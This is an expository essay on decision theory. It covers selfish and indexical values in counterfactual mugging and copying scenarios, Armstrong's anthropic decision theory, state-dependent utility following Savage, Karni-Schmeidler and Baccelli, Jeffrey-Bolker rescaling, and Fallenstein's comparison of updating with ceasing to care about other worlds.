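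Dai thinks we can't have started out as fixed-description agents, because we aren't born with detailed descriptions of ourselves. We may be one of the other types, or we may have started as one and then changed ourselves into the fixed type. A commenter suggested that an agent doesn't need to start with a description, because it can point to itself. He compared this to a file offset, a number that gives the location of data on a computer. The same offset leads to the same data wherever the computer is moved, but to different data on another computer. The comparison explains how a baby could favour itself without knowing much about itself. It also explains why copying causes trouble, since each copy's pointer refers to a different person.

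### Why a selfish agent might rewrite itself

Perception-based and narrowing agents are not *reflectively consistent*, which means they would want to replace their own way of deciding. Before Omega tosses the coin, the narrowing agent cares about both of its possible later selves and wants to pay on tails. If it can rewrite itself, it will make sure that it still cares about both after seeing the coin.

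One commenter wasn't troubled by this, because he doubted that counterfactual mugging had a right answer. Dai replied with a case in which nobody has to care about a branch that didn't happen. An egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist wants that copy to choose the two units, since either copy will be its future self. But the copy that makes the choice will be an egoist too, and will take the one unit. The original egoist would therefore want to become some other kind of agent before being copied.

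The egoist's rule, "care about my own future", covers two people before the copying and only one afterwards. An egoist that wants its successors to keep caring about both must therefore give them a different rule. It must do this before the copying, because afterwards each copy, like Christiano's creature on Tuesday, has no reason to go back to caring about both.

### Freezing, rewinding or keeping selfish values

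Dai considers three things that we could do if we found that our values had been narrowing in this way.

We could freeze the agent's values. An agent whose values are narrowing would choose this itself, because a successor with a fixed copy of its current values will serve those values best. Freezing stops further narrowing but doesn't restore concern already lost. An agent that freezes its values the day before Omega's toss will pay on tails, while one that freezes them just after seeing tails will keep its $100. The second agent will still pay if Omega comes back with a new coin, because both of the selves that the new coin could produce will have seen the first coin land tails.

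We could instead restore our earlier values. Dai points out that an artificial agent would judge its decision theory by that same theory, whereas people judge themselves by what he calls "normativity" or "philosophy", which he finds mysterious. A person might therefore decide that letting observations change her values was a mistake, even if her present values give her no reason to undo it. If she reverses the change caused by seeing tails, she will again care about her self in the world where the coin landed heads, and will pay Omega.

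But the same argument applies to every earlier observation, since each made her stop caring about the people who hadn't shared it. Once she has undone every observation, she is no longer selfish. She cares about everyone, as a narrowing agent does at the start, and has no special concern for the person she turned out to be.

That result depends partly on how Dai describes the starting point. An agent could instead begin by caring only about the people it might turn out to be. But this makes little difference if we go back to before the agent has observed anything, because at that point it might turn out to be anyone.

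If we don't want to go back that far, we need a reason to stop somewhere. Dai raised a similar problem in a later discussion with Anthony DiGiovanni, the critic of updatelessness. Suppose you resolve that if you ever become convinced of updatelessness, you will adopt it from the standpoint you have today. When that happens, you may think that you would have made the same resolution at fifteen if you had known about the idea, so why not act as if you had? DiGiovanni answered that failing to do so is a mistake only from the perspective of a hypothetical earlier self, and that this perspective isn't his. Another participant asked whether Dai would want his ten-year-old self to be able to fix his values permanently.

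Going back would be more attractive if selfishness rested on an error. A commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?* wondered whether people really have selfish values, or unknowingly assume that other people's experiences are less real than their own. Someone who gave up that assumption might find that she had never wanted to favour herself. The commenter doubted that neuroscience alone could settle which description was right, because deciding which findings count as evidence for each would take a moral judgement.

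The last possibility is to keep a decision theory that looks irrational. Dai suggests we might defend this by saying we value a way of deciding that isn't too alien to us. On this view, the copy that takes one unit of pleasure for itself can admit that its earlier self would have wanted it to choose otherwise, but still prefer to be the sort of creature that looks after itself. Dai doesn't choose among the three responses, and he concludes that selfishness may raise as many philosophical difficulties as altruism.

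### Unequal concern without "me"

Dai has said that updatelessness doesn't require equal concern for all one's copies, though people sometimes think it does. An updateless agent can value some copies more than others, provided that the weights never change, whatever it observes.

In the two rooms, for example, an agent might value a chocolate for room 1 three times as much as a chocolate for room 2. One chocolate for room 1 is then worth 3, and two for room 2 are worth 2. Both copies prefer the delivery to room 1, even though the copy in room 2 would get nothing. An indexically selfish copy in room 2 would want the chocolates for herself.

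Fixed weights can even lead an updateless agent to refuse Omega. Suppose it has always cared 200 times as much about money on tails as about money on heads. By its prior, paying is worth ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 200 × 100 = −5,000, so it never planned to pay. If Omega swapped the two sides of the coin and asked for the $100 on heads, the same agent would pay gladly, since the prize would then go to the self it favours. An agent that cares only about whichever self it finds itself to be will refuse either way. So an agent's refusal to pay on tails doesn't by itself show that it is indexically selfish. (The weight λ from the previous section could also be below 0.01 for either reason.)

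### The dispute over Armstrong's selfish agents

If observations can change a selfish agent's values, we need to know how it should decide afterwards. Armstrong and Dai disagreed about this in the discussion of Armstrong's LessWrong post *Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (2011). The post discusses a puzzle in which a machine creates one person, in room 1, if a coin lands heads, and two identical people, in rooms 1 and 2, if it lands tails.

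Armstrong couldn't recommend that selfish copies follow a plan they had all agreed on, because they want different things. He argued instead that a selfish copy faces the same payoffs as someone who cares about the average welfare of the copies, so the two should make the same choices.

Dai asked what happens if you tell a selfish copy that she is in room 1 and offer her a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. Let *x* be the price of the ticket in dollars. Armstrong first worked out what she would have planned before hearing her room number. On heads she is certain to be in room 1, so she gains 1 − *x*. On tails she has an even chance of being in room 2, where she wouldn't have to buy the ticket, so her average loss is *x*/2. The plan is worth

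½(1 − *x*) − ½(*x*/2) = ½ − ¾*x*

She should therefore plan to buy at any price below about 67 cents. Once she knows that she is in room 1, however, she no longer cares about the copy who might be in room 2, and she counts the whole of the loss on tails:

½(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = ½ − *x*

Now she will buy only below 50 cents. Armstrong explained that telling her "you are in room 1" changes her utility as well as her information. She can either stick to her plan or abandon it and risk letting someone exploit the change by trading with her before and after it.

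But the second calculation leaves out part of what she has learned. Suppose she first gave heads a probability of one-half and each of the two rooms on tails a probability of one-quarter. Learning that she isn't in room 2 would then make heads twice as likely as tails, and she would still be willing to pay 67 cents. Armstrong's copy instead keeps heads and tails equally likely and, for the tails case, shifts all her concern to the person in room 1.

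Dai then applied this way of deciding to an example in which someone takes 100 people off the street, tosses a fair coin, tells 99 of them how it landed, and tells the remaining one the opposite. If you hear "heads", you should presumably be willing to pay up to 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. On Dai's reading of Armstrong, though, a selfish agent has to average over only the people who might be "me", here those who heard "heads". Suppose the ticket's price is *x* dollars. If the coin landed heads, there are 99 such people, and their average gain is 1 − *x*. If it landed tails, there is only one, and he loses *x*. The expected gain from buying is therefore ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x*, so the agent won't pay more than 50 cents, even though the report was 99 percent reliable.

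Such an agent changes its odds only when its evidence rules a world out completely. Dai added that if the universe is infinite and everything that can happen happens somewhere, no evidence can rule out a world, because in every world each possible report reaches someone. The agent would then never learn anything that affected its bets.

Armstrong replied that one should average over all 100 people. If they buy the ticket whenever they hear "heads", 99 people gain 1 − *x* on heads and one person loses *x* on tails, so the policy is worth

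½ × (1/100) × [99(1 − *x*) − *x*]

This is positive for any price below 99 cents. Dai answered that Armstrong hadn't averaged over everyone in the two rooms. If he had, the copy in room 1 would have paid up to 67 cents instead of 50. Armstrong gave a preliminary response that if we count only the people who heard "heads", we must also consider that a person is much more likely to hear "heads" when the coin landed heads.

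That gives the right answer. The gain on heads has a weight of ½ × 0.99 and the loss on tails a weight of ½ × 0.01, so the agent will pay up to 99 cents. But the same correction applies to the two-room case, where a copy is certain to be in room 1 on heads and has only an even chance of being there on tails. She will then pay up to 67 cents, as she planned. The correction protects Armstrong's agent from Dai's objection by removing the change of mind that Armstrong attributed to a change in her utility. The objection therefore succeeds against an agent that narrows its concern and ignores how likely its evidence was, but it doesn't show that all selfish agents bet badly.

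### Does extending one's values serve them?

These calculations give a selfish person no reason to care about anyone else. If she is in room 1 and gives up one unit of pleasure so that her copy can have two, she does worse by her current values. Telling her to adopt the values her earlier self would have wanted her to have would be like helping someone who wants to win at chess by making her indifferent to losing. She would be satisfied without having got what she wanted.

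Dai discussed this drawback in connection with a case in which someone must choose between two boxes, Left and Right. Taking Right costs a small fee. An almost infallible predictor has put a bomb in Left if it expected her to take Right, and she can see the bomb. An updateless agent still takes Left, because agents with that policy hardly ever find a bomb there and don't pay the fee.

An indexically selfish person takes Right, even if she might be the predictor's simulation. A simulation will cease to exist as soon as it chooses, so only the real person's burns matter to her. A commenter pointed out that before opening her eyes she would have wanted to bind herself to take Left. Dai agreed, but thought she could answer that she never bound herself and that taking Right is rational given her values. He wasn't sure how to reply without showing that something was wrong with the values themselves.

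The commenter suggested that she could become updateless from that moment on and count only the copies who see the bomb, in which case she would still take Right. Dai replied that even this would make her selfish in a different and perhaps alien way, since she would no longer care specifically about whoever she found herself to be. She might reasonably want to think about it for much longer first. Without the technology to rewrite her own mind, she probably couldn't make the commitment binding either.

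One answer to this worry is that selfish concern was never well defined for cases of copying, so extending it may not replace anything. Armstrong adopted this view after *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* reopened the question of what selfish copies should pay. The paper pointed out that the question can't be settled by asking what the copies would have committed to beforehand, because they didn't exist before the machine created them.

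In the 2017 version of his paper, Armstrong distinguishes two kinds of selfishness using a coin toss and two possible people, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On heads, only one of them exists, and it is equally likely to be either. On tails, both exist. Each person who exists can pay £*x* for a ticket worth £1 on tails. A *physically selfish* Sleeping Beauty cares only about Sleeping Beauty. A *psychologically selfish* one also cares only about herself on tails, but on heads she cares about whichever of the two exists, because that person has her mind.

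| What happens | Probability | Value to a physically selfish Sleeping Beauty | Value to a psychologically selfish one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, and only Sleeping Beauty exists | ¼ | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, and only Snow White exists | ¼ | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, and both exist | ½ | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |
| Expected value of buying | | ½ − ¾*x* | ½ − *x* |

The physically selfish Sleeping Beauty will pay up to about 67 pence, and the psychologically selfish one up to 50 pence. In everyday life you couldn't tell them apart, because each of us has one body and one continuing mind, and looking after one means looking after the other. They would differ over a teleporter that scans you, builds a copy of you elsewhere and destroys the original. The psychologically selfish person would use it willingly, while the physically selfish one might well refuse.

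Armstrong notes that even a selfish agent has to care about some future version of itself, or we couldn't say that it makes decisions. Ordinary selfishness doesn't specify which versions to include when there are several. A person who decides to care about her copies could therefore say that she has settled a question her old preferences left open. A reader of Armstrong's objected that some ways of settling it may still be better than others. Similarly, people who have only seen sparrows, crows and pigeons may disagree about whether a penguin is a bird, but there could still be a best answer.

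The reply is more convincing for someone who is about to be copied than for someone who already knows which copy she is. If she has read the number on her door and wants the chocolate delivered to her own room, room 1, she has a definite preference, even if the meaning of "selfish" was unclear before.

It helps even less with Nesov's original case, which involves no copying. The self who would have seen heads has the agent's body and mind, so both kinds of selfishness identify her as the agent. But neither determines whether a prize she would have won on heads has any value to her on tails, and most selfish people would probably say they want money they can spend.

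## Can behaviour reveal whether probabilities or utilities were changed?

An agent that pays Omega on tails may be deciding by the probabilities it held before the toss, or it may care about the self who would have seen heads. If its concern for each self matches the prior odds, the two explanations predict the same payments. An observer can tell which is right only by finding another choice where the predictions differ. This is hard because probability and utility affect the agent's choices only through their product.

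### What choices fix

So far a dollar has had the same utility on heads as on tails. *State-dependent utility* drops that restriction. Let *u*(*s*, *x*) be the utility of outcome *x* in state *s*, so that the same outcome can be worth more in one state than in another. If a policy brings *x*(*s*) in state *s*, its expected utility is

EU = Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*s*, *x*(*s*))

Now take any other probabilities *p*′ that are positive wherever *p* is positive, and adjust the utilities to match:

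*u*′(*s*, *x*) = *u*(*s*, *x*) × *p*(*s*)/*p*′(*s*)

When the agent multiplies *u*′ by *p*′, the new probability cancels, leaving the original product of probability and utility. Every policy keeps its expected utility, so the agent makes the same choices.

Suppose the agent in the mugging gives heads a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.5. The utility of the prize becomes 10,000 × 0.5/0.1 = 50,000, and the utility of losing $100 on tails becomes −100 × 0.5/0.9, or about −55.6. Paying is still worth 0.1 × 50,000 − 0.9 × 55.6 = 4,950.

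| Probability of heads | Utility of the prize on heads | Utility of losing $100 on tails | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000 | −100 | 4,950 |
| 0.1 | 50,000 | −55.6 | 4,950 |
| 0.001 | 5,000,000 | −50.05 | 4,950 |
| 0 | Any number | −50 | −50 |

In the second row, a dollar on heads is worth nine times as much as a dollar on tails, which makes up for heads being one-ninth as likely. The agent's choices reveal only the rate at which it will trade dollars on tails for dollars on heads. Here the rate is one for one, and many combinations of belief and concern produce it.

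Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, points out that if there are finitely many states, one can describe every agent that maximises expected utility as having the same prior, with all the states equally likely. This description represents all differences in the agents' behaviour as differences in their utilities.

Giving the agents more evidence doesn't help us distinguish them. Suppose a witness makes a report that is twice as likely if the coin landed heads. An agent that began at 0.5 now gives heads a probability of 2/3, and one that began at 0.1 gives it 2/11. With the utilities in the table, the first values paying at about 6,633 and the second at about 9,045. The second agent's value for every policy is 15/11 times the first's, so the two still agree about what to do.

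### When a probability is zero

In the last row of the table, *p*′(heads) is zero, so the formula for *u*′ divides by zero. No other number works either, because the prize adds nothing to expected utility. Only the cost on tails remains, so the agent refuses.

Concern for the other self avoided this because it was part of the value of the tails outcome. The utilities here can't include that concern, since *u*(tails, *x*) depends only on what happens on tails. An observer who allows only utilities of this kind can therefore conclude that an agent that plans to pay gives heads some probability, but can't tell how much.

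Refusing to pay doesn't prove that an agent has ruled out heads. Baccelli shows that a state's probability can be changed from zero to positive without changing the agent's behaviour, provided the agent is indifferent between all outcomes in that state. So an agent that has ruled out heads acts just like one that gives heads an even chance but doesn't care what happens if the coin lands heads.

Choices reveal more about desires than about beliefs, because the adjustment multiplies all the utilities in a state by the same positive number. On heads, the agent still prefers more money to less and still finds a gain of $10,000 a hundred times as good as a gain of $100. Its attitude to risk within each state does not change either. Its choices leave only one question about its desires open, which is how much an outcome in one state matters compared with an outcome in another. People disagree about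 this question in the mugging.

### Savage's assumption

The statistician Leonard Savage's method is the best-known way to derive both probabilities and utilities from choices. He obtained unique probabilities by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state. If $100 is as good on heads as on tails, an agent that would rather win it on heads must think heads more likely, and an agent that has no preference must give both sides the same probability.

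The assumption excludes all the alternative descriptions in the table. For *u*′ to be the same in every state, the ratio *p*(*s*)/*p*′(*s*) must be too. Since both sets of probabilities add up to one, the ratio must be one, which makes *p*′ equal to *p*.

Savage tried to build the assumption into his axioms about choice. One requires that if you prefer one outcome to another, you prefer it in every state you regard as possible. Another requires that changing the prize doesn't change which event you would rather bet on. But the agent that gives heads a probability of 0.1 satisfies both axioms. It prefers more money to less whether the coin lands heads or tails, and for any prize *R* it values a bet on heads at 0.1 × 5*R* and a bet on tails at 0.9 × 0.556*R*, both half of *R*. Savage's axioms exclude some kinds of state-dependent utility, but not this one. Baccelli credits Schervish, Seidenfeld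 and Kadane (1990) with pressing the problem especially forcefully. Aumann had raised it with Savage himself long before, in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987).

Savage's assumption is also often false. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, give the examples of insuring one's life, one's health or an irreplaceable heirloom. A sailor with no heirs would rather win $100 if she comes home from a voyage than if she drowns. She may prefer this even if she expects to drown, because money would be no use to her if she drowned. Someone who used Savage's method to infer her beliefs from her bets would wrongly conclude that she thinks she is more likely to come home than to drown.

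One could treat having $100 while alive and leaving $100 behind as different outcomes, each worth the same whenever it occurs. Savage's method compares acts that bring the same outcome in every state, so the sailor would then have to consider an act that lets her enjoy $100 alive even in the state where she has drowned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* report a result by Gaifman and Liu that needs only two such acts, which reduces the difficulty without removing it.

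Before the toss in the mugging, it seems safe to assume that money is worth the same to the agent on heads as on tails, because the agent will be able to spend it either way and a dollar buys as much in both cases. After the coin lands tails, this assumption is no longer safe. People who would refuse to pay may do so because they think dollars on heads have stopped counting, and assuming that both kinds of dollar still count equally means assuming that these people are wrong about their own values.

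### Asking about other odds

Karni and Schmeidler suggest that an observer should ask what a person would choose if the probabilities were given. Their example is a football fan who can watch a game at the stadium or on television at home, and who enjoys the stadium less in the rain. Her choice today depends on both how likely she thinks rain is and how much she minds getting wet. But she can also say what she would do if the forecast gave a 15 percent chance of rain, or 5 percent. Those answers depend only on her tastes, because the question supplies the probability. Once an observer knows her tastes, her actual choice reveals how likely she thinks rain is.

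The same method distinguishes the agents in the first two rows of the table. If both suppose that heads has a chance of one in 200, the agent that values dollars equally on both sides values the policy of paying at 0.005 × 10,000 − 0.995 × 100 = −49.5, so it would refuse. The agent that values dollars on heads nine times as much values the policy at 0.005 × 50,000 − 0.995 × 55.6, or about 195, so it would pay.

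For this to work, the agent's hypothetical preferences have to be consistent with its actual ones. If two acts differ only in what happens in one state that the agent regards as possible, it has to rank them the same way in both settings. It also has to compare outcomes across states. The fan must be able to say whether she would rather be at the stadium in the rain or at home in the sunshine, although nobody could offer her that choice. Karni and Schmeidler admit that such choices are hard to imagine, but they think the comparisons make sense.

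Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, require an agent's actual preferences to be consistent with those it would have under one hypothetical set of probabilities. According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), this doesn't make the agent's own probabilities unique, because the result depends on which hypothetical set one picks. Karni and Schmeidler's fuller set of comparisons makes them unique, except for states in which the agent doesn't care what happens.

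People sometimes reveal the same information through actions that change how likely the states are, a situation economists call *moral hazard*. A traveller who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land changes her chance of surviving the journey, and so shows how she compares outcomes under different odds. Suppose that before Omega's toss, each of the two agents could buy an extra percentage point on its own probability of heads. If both intend to pay Omega, the first would give up to $101 for the extra point and the second about $479. Their choices now differ, though they agreed about everything when they couldn't influence the coin.

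Nesov's agent can't take this test, because the coin has already landed. Even if it could, the result could be interpreted another way. Baccelli considers agents whose probabilities and utilities both depend on the act they choose, and shows that the two effects can cancel out, so that these agents behave like ordinary ones. To infer the agents' beliefs from what they pay for the extra point, an observer must assume that buying it doesn't change how much they care about each outcome.

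### Nesov's two measures

Savage treats the agent's acts as separate from the states of the world. Richard Jeffrey's theory, which ranks propositions by how welcome the news of their truth would be, does not, so "I pay Omega" is a proposition with its own probability. This removes the problem of imagining one outcome in every state, but it introduces another way for different pairs of probabilities and utilities to fit the same preferences. This result is due to Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making* (Samet and Schmeidler, 2019) reports that Kurt Gödel suggested part of it to Jeffrey.

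Nesov found a simple way to present it. Give each possibility *x* a probability *p*(*x*) and a utility *u*(*x*), with the utilities scaled so that they are all positive and average one. Multiply the two to get *q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) × *u*(*x*). For an event *A*, which is a set of possibilities, let *P*(*A*) be the sum of the *p*'s in it and *Q*(*A*) the sum of the *q*'s. The expected utility of *A* is then

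EU(*A*) = *Q*(*A*)/*P*(*A*)

*Q* adds up to one over all the possibilities, as *P* does, so it looks like a second set of probabilities. One can then mix the two without changing which events the agent prefers. For example, *A* might have a *P* of 0.4 and a *Q* of 0.6, and *B* a *P* of 0.6 and a *Q* of 0.4.

| New measures | *A*: *P*, *Q* | EU(*A*) | *B*: *P*, *Q* | EU(*B*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
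| Unchanged | 0.40, 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.67 |
| *P*′ = 0.8*P* + 0.2*Q*, *Q*′ = 0.2*P* + 0.8*Q* | 0.44, 0.56 | 1.27 | 0.56, 0.44 | 0.79 |
| *P*′ = 0.4*P* + 0.6*Q*, *Q*′ = 0.2*P* + 0.8*Q* | 0.52, 0.56 | 1.08 | 0.48, 0.44 | 0.92 |

The agent prefers *A* in every row. But *A* is less likely than *B* in the first two rows and more likely in the third, so we can't even tell from the agent's preferences which event it thinks is more likely.

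The general rule is easy to derive. Let *P*′ = *aP* + *bQ* and *Q*′ = *cP* + *dQ*, and write *r* for the old expected utility *Q*/*P*. The new expected utility is

*Q*′/*P*′ = (*c* + *dr*)/(*a* + *br*)

If *P*′ stays positive, this rises with *r* exactly when the determinant *ad* − *bc* is positive. The determinant is 0.6 in the second row and 0.2 in the third. Swapping the two formulas in the second row changes it to −0.6 and reverses the agent's preferences.

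Abram Demski, building on an idea of Scott Garrabrant's, draws this as a diagram. Each event is an arrow from the origin that goes *P*(*A*) to the right and *Q*(*A*) up, or down if *Q*(*A*) is negative. If two events can't both happen, the arrow for the event that one or the other happens is the sum of their arrows. An event's expected utility is the slope of its arrow, and the agent prefers events with higher slopes. Rotating the diagram changes every slope but keeps the arrows in the same order, as long as none of them passes the vertical. The mathematics doesn't require any particular pair of axes, so which part of an arrow one calls "probability" is partly a matter of choice.

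The choice is narrower if some outcomes are extremely good and others extremely bad. The new probability of a possibility, *p*(*x*) × (*a* + *b* × *u*(*x*)), must never be negative, even though utilities can now be below zero. If there is no limit to how good or how bad outcomes can be, only *b* = 0 satisfies this, so the probabilities are unique.

Turning the diagram can have the odd effect of making an agent's choice evidence about which world it is in. In Demski's example, an agent equally likely to be in either of two worlds can go left or right. In one world, the left path leads to a golden city worth +1 and the right path to bandits worth −1. In the other, the right path leads to a pleasant village worth +0.5 and the left path to a swamp worth −0.5. Going left is better on average, by 0.25 to −0.25, and after a turn of 30 degrees it is still better, by about 0.97 to 0.29. Before the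 turn, the agent's chance of being in the world with the golden city was 50 percent whichever way it went. After the turn, the chance is only about 25 percent if it goes left and about 69 percent if it goes right.

Something similar happens in the mugging. Suppose that before the toss, the agent considers itself equally likely to pay or refuse. If we double the probability that it pays and the coin lands heads, relative to the probability that it refuses, and adjust everything else by the same rule, the value of paying falls from $4,950 to about $3,311, which still beats refusing. But the chance of heads is now 67 percent if the agent pays and 50 percent if it refuses, as though its decision were evidence about a fair coin. Only the original description, among those that Nesov's mixing allows here, keeps the coin independent of the decision. Someone who knows that the coin is independent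 can therefore reject the others, but that knowledge comes from how coins work, not from the agent's preferences.

The rescaling that Savage's critics use multiplies the probability of a possibility by a factor that depends on its state, whereas mixing uses a factor that depends on its utility. Rescaling keeps the coin independent of the agent's decision, but in general it changes which news the agent would be happier to hear. An observer who knew both what the agent would choose and what it would be glad to learn could rule out many descriptions that fit its choices alone.

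### Optimism and contentment

Samet and Schmeidler illustrate the effect of mixing with Eve, who has submitted a paper to a journal that may reject it, ask for a revision or accept it. In one description, the three results are equally likely and have utilities of 0, 1/2 and 1. In another, their probabilities are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and their utilities are 0, 3/4 and 1. Eve is more optimistic in the second description, but also easier to satisfy, because a request for revision gives her three quarters of the utility of acceptance.

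Both descriptions fit the same preferences. Suppose Eve hears that the journal has either accepted or rejected the paper. The first Eve values this news at 1/2, the same as a request for revision. The second now gives acceptance a probability of 3/4, so she values the news at 3/4, which is also how much she values a request for revision. Whichever pieces of news we ask her to compare, her greater optimism about acceptance is balanced by her greater contentment with a request for revision.

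As with the football fan, more comparisons can restore a unique answer. Samet and Schmeidler consider what Eve would be glad to learn if she had acted differently, with different results in the same circumstances. If her preferences across all these acts meet certain conditions, only one pair of probabilities and utilities represents them. The conditions include that she regards the same events as possible whatever she has done, and that her acts don't change which events she considers more likely. An observer has to assume that these conditions hold to rule out the other Eve.

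### Preferences that need particular probabilities

Adjusting the utilities cannot compensate for every choice of probabilities, and Nesov gives a case in which no utility function works. Suppose that *a*, *b* and *c* are equally likely, and that the agent prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*. "*a* or *c*" is then worth the average of *u*(*a*) and *u*(*c*), and "*b* or *c*" the average of *u*(*b*) and *u*(*c*). For any utility function with these preferences, "*a* or *c*" has to be better than "*b* or *c*", because *a* is better than *b*.

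An agent with the opposite preference between the two combinations may still be rational, but it can't consider the three possibilities equally likely. It might give *a* a probability of 0.1 and *b* and *c* 0.45 each, with utilities of 3, 2 and 0. "*a* or *c*" is then worth 0.3/0.55, or about 0.55, and "*b* or *c*" is worth 0.9/0.9 = 1. The agent prefers *a* to *b* but would rather hear "*b* or *c*" than "*a* or *c*", because "*a* or *c*" most likely means *c*.

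Preferences of this kind carry information about probability. Nesov took the example to show that one can't choose a prior without considering what the agent values. The example is also evidence against treating an agent's probabilities as an arbitrary addition to its utilities, because some priors don't fit its preferences under any utilities.

### Belief and explanation

If two descriptions fit all of an agent's preferences, whether only one of them can be correct depends on what probabilities are. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (Easwaran 2014) describes the orthodox view, on which preferences come first, and probabilities and utilities are mathematical constructions that represent them. On this view, an agent that gives heads a probability of 0.1 and an agent that gives it 0.5 are the same agent under two descriptions, provided all their preferences match. Asking which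 description is correct would be like asking whether a room is really 20 degrees Celsius or 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

Easwaran prefers to start with probabilities and utilities and derive from them what an agent ought to prefer. He points out that the orthodox theorems don't show that the probability they construct is the agent's actual degree of belief. Beliefs are also supposed to be accurate, as well as to guide action. An agent that gives heads a probability of 0.1 on every toss of a fair coin will make poor forecasts, since about half the tosses will land heads. Caring nine times as much about money on heads may keep its bets sensible, but it won't make its forecasts more accurate.

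Someone who thinks preferences are central to measuring belief can still hold that there is more to an agent than its choices. In *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, Elliott favours explaining numerical degrees of belief by how beliefs and desires together produce preferences, but he also treats beliefs as real attitudes that influence what someone does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists regard a preference as a judgement that explains choices, not as the choices themselves. On these views, two agents could behave alike for different reasons, just as two people might both give up sugar, one for her health and the other to save money.

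For counterfactual mugging, the second kind of view seems more useful, because both sides distinguish what the agent believes about the coin from how it decides. If an updateless agent sees tails and is then offered an ordinary bet on how the coin landed, with no predictor involved, it will bet on tails at almost any odds, because doing so is part of the best policy. An agent that pays Omega out of concern for its other self will make the same bet. Both agents will also give up $100 for the sake of the case where the coin lands heads, so these choices don't tell them apart. To find out whether a payer is using an old probability or acting on a present concern, one would have to ask it or look at how it reaches its decision.

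## Is updating the same as ceasing to care about other worlds?

Benja Fallenstein considered and rejected the idea that an agent that updates keeps its probabilities and just stops caring about worlds that don't contain it. The idea has some appeal because an agent that has ruled out heads acts just like one that doesn't care what happens if the coin lands heads. Ceasing to care matches updating in most decisions, but the two can differ when an agent's choice affects whether the agent is there to make it.

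### Three rules

To compare the two, Fallenstein adds a function *m*(*w*, π) to the updateless rule. It is 1 if the agent making the decision exists in world *w* when its policy is π, and 0 if it doesn't. "The agent making the decision" means someone with exactly the agent's present experiences and memories. In the mugging, *m* is 1 on tails and 0 on heads, because the self who sees heads never hears Omega ask for money.

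Here *u*(*w*, π) is the utility of what π brings about in *w*. The three rules score the two policies in the mugging as follows.

| Rule | What it maximises | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateless | Σ *P*(*w*) × *u*(*w*, π) | 4,950 | 0 |
| Naive Bayesian | Σ *P*(*w*) × *m*(*w*, π) × *u*(*w*, π), divided by Σ *P*(*w*) × *m*(*w*, π) | −100 | 0 |
| Pseudo-Bayesian | Σ *P*(*w*) × *m*(*w*, π) × *u*(*w*, π) | −50 | 0 |

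The naive Bayesian rule updates by dropping the worlds where the agent doesn't exist and dividing the probabilities of the rest by their total, so that they add up to one. The pseudo-Bayesian rule leaves out the division. It keeps the prior and assigns zero utility to every world without the agent, so it is the updateless rule with *m* × *u* as the utility function.

The last two rules agree whenever the divisor is the same for every policy. Call the divisor *Z*(π). It is the prior probability that the agent will exist to make the decision, if its policy is π. By definition,

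pseudo-Bayesian score of π = *Z*(π) × naive Bayesian score of π

If *Z*(π) is the same positive number for every policy, one set of scores is a fixed multiple of the other, so both rules choose the same policy. In the mugging, *Z* is ½ whether the agent pays or refuses, so paying scores −50 under one rule and −100 under the other.

*Z* is also constant in any decision where the agent's choice has no effect on which observations it makes. Nearly all the decisions people face are like this, and in them nobody could tell from an agent's choices whether it had updated or stopped caring about other worlds. In the comments on *SUDT*, Fallenstein accepts that the two descriptions give the same result in the mugging.

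### The button

The case of the button Omega gives you in 2100 shows what happens when the choice does affect the observation. You get the button only if humanity survived and Omega predicted that you would press it, or if humanity died out and Omega predicted that you wouldn't. As before, the two fates are equally likely in advance and 1 percent of Omega's predictions are wrong. Pressing needn't kill you. A small loss is enough, so suppose survival is worth 1,000, extinction is worth 0, and pressing subtracts 1.

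| World | Prior probability | If your policy is to press | If your policy is not to press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survived, prediction right | 0.495 | Button, 999 | No button, 1,000 |
| Humanity survived, prediction wrong | 0.005 | No button, 1,000 | Button, 1,000 |
| Humanity died, prediction right | 0.495 | No button, 0 | Button, 0 |
| Humanity died, prediction wrong | 0.005 | Button, −1 | No button, 0 |

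The updateless rule counts all four worlds. Pressing scores 0.495 × 999 + 0.005 × 1,000 − 0.005 × 1 = 499.5, and not pressing scores 500, so not pressing is slightly better. The pseudo-Bayesian rule counts only the worlds where you have the button. Pressing then scores 0.495 × 999 − 0.005 × 1 = 494.5, and not pressing scores 0.005 × 1,000 = 5. The naive Bayesian rule divides these two scores by the probability of having the button, which is ½ under either policy, giving 989 and 10. Pressing is better under both the pseudo-Bayesian and naive Bayesian rules.

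Yet pressing saves nobody, and it doesn't lead to a better result than not pressing in any of the four worlds. So no fixed weights on these worlds could favour pressing, whether the weights stand for probability or for concern. The two rules favour it only because their weights change with the policy being assessed. If you are someone who presses, you will usually have the button in a world where humanity survived, so the rules count that world and leave out the one where it died. If you don't press, they do the reverse.

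In Fallenstein's problem, you wake up in 2100 whatever Omega predicts. Your choice only affects whether someone exists with your exact experiences, including that of the button. Fallenstein nevertheless presents this as a problem about influencing one's own existence.

### What is a world without you worth?

Fallenstein's other objection applies only to the pseudo-Bayesian rule. The zero point of a utility function is normally arbitrary, like the zero on a thermometer. Adding *k* to all utilities adds *k* to every policy's updateless and naive Bayesian scores, so the policy that ranks highest under each rule stays the same. But it adds *k* × *Z*(π) to the pseudo-Bayesian score, which can differ between policies and so can change which one ranks highest.

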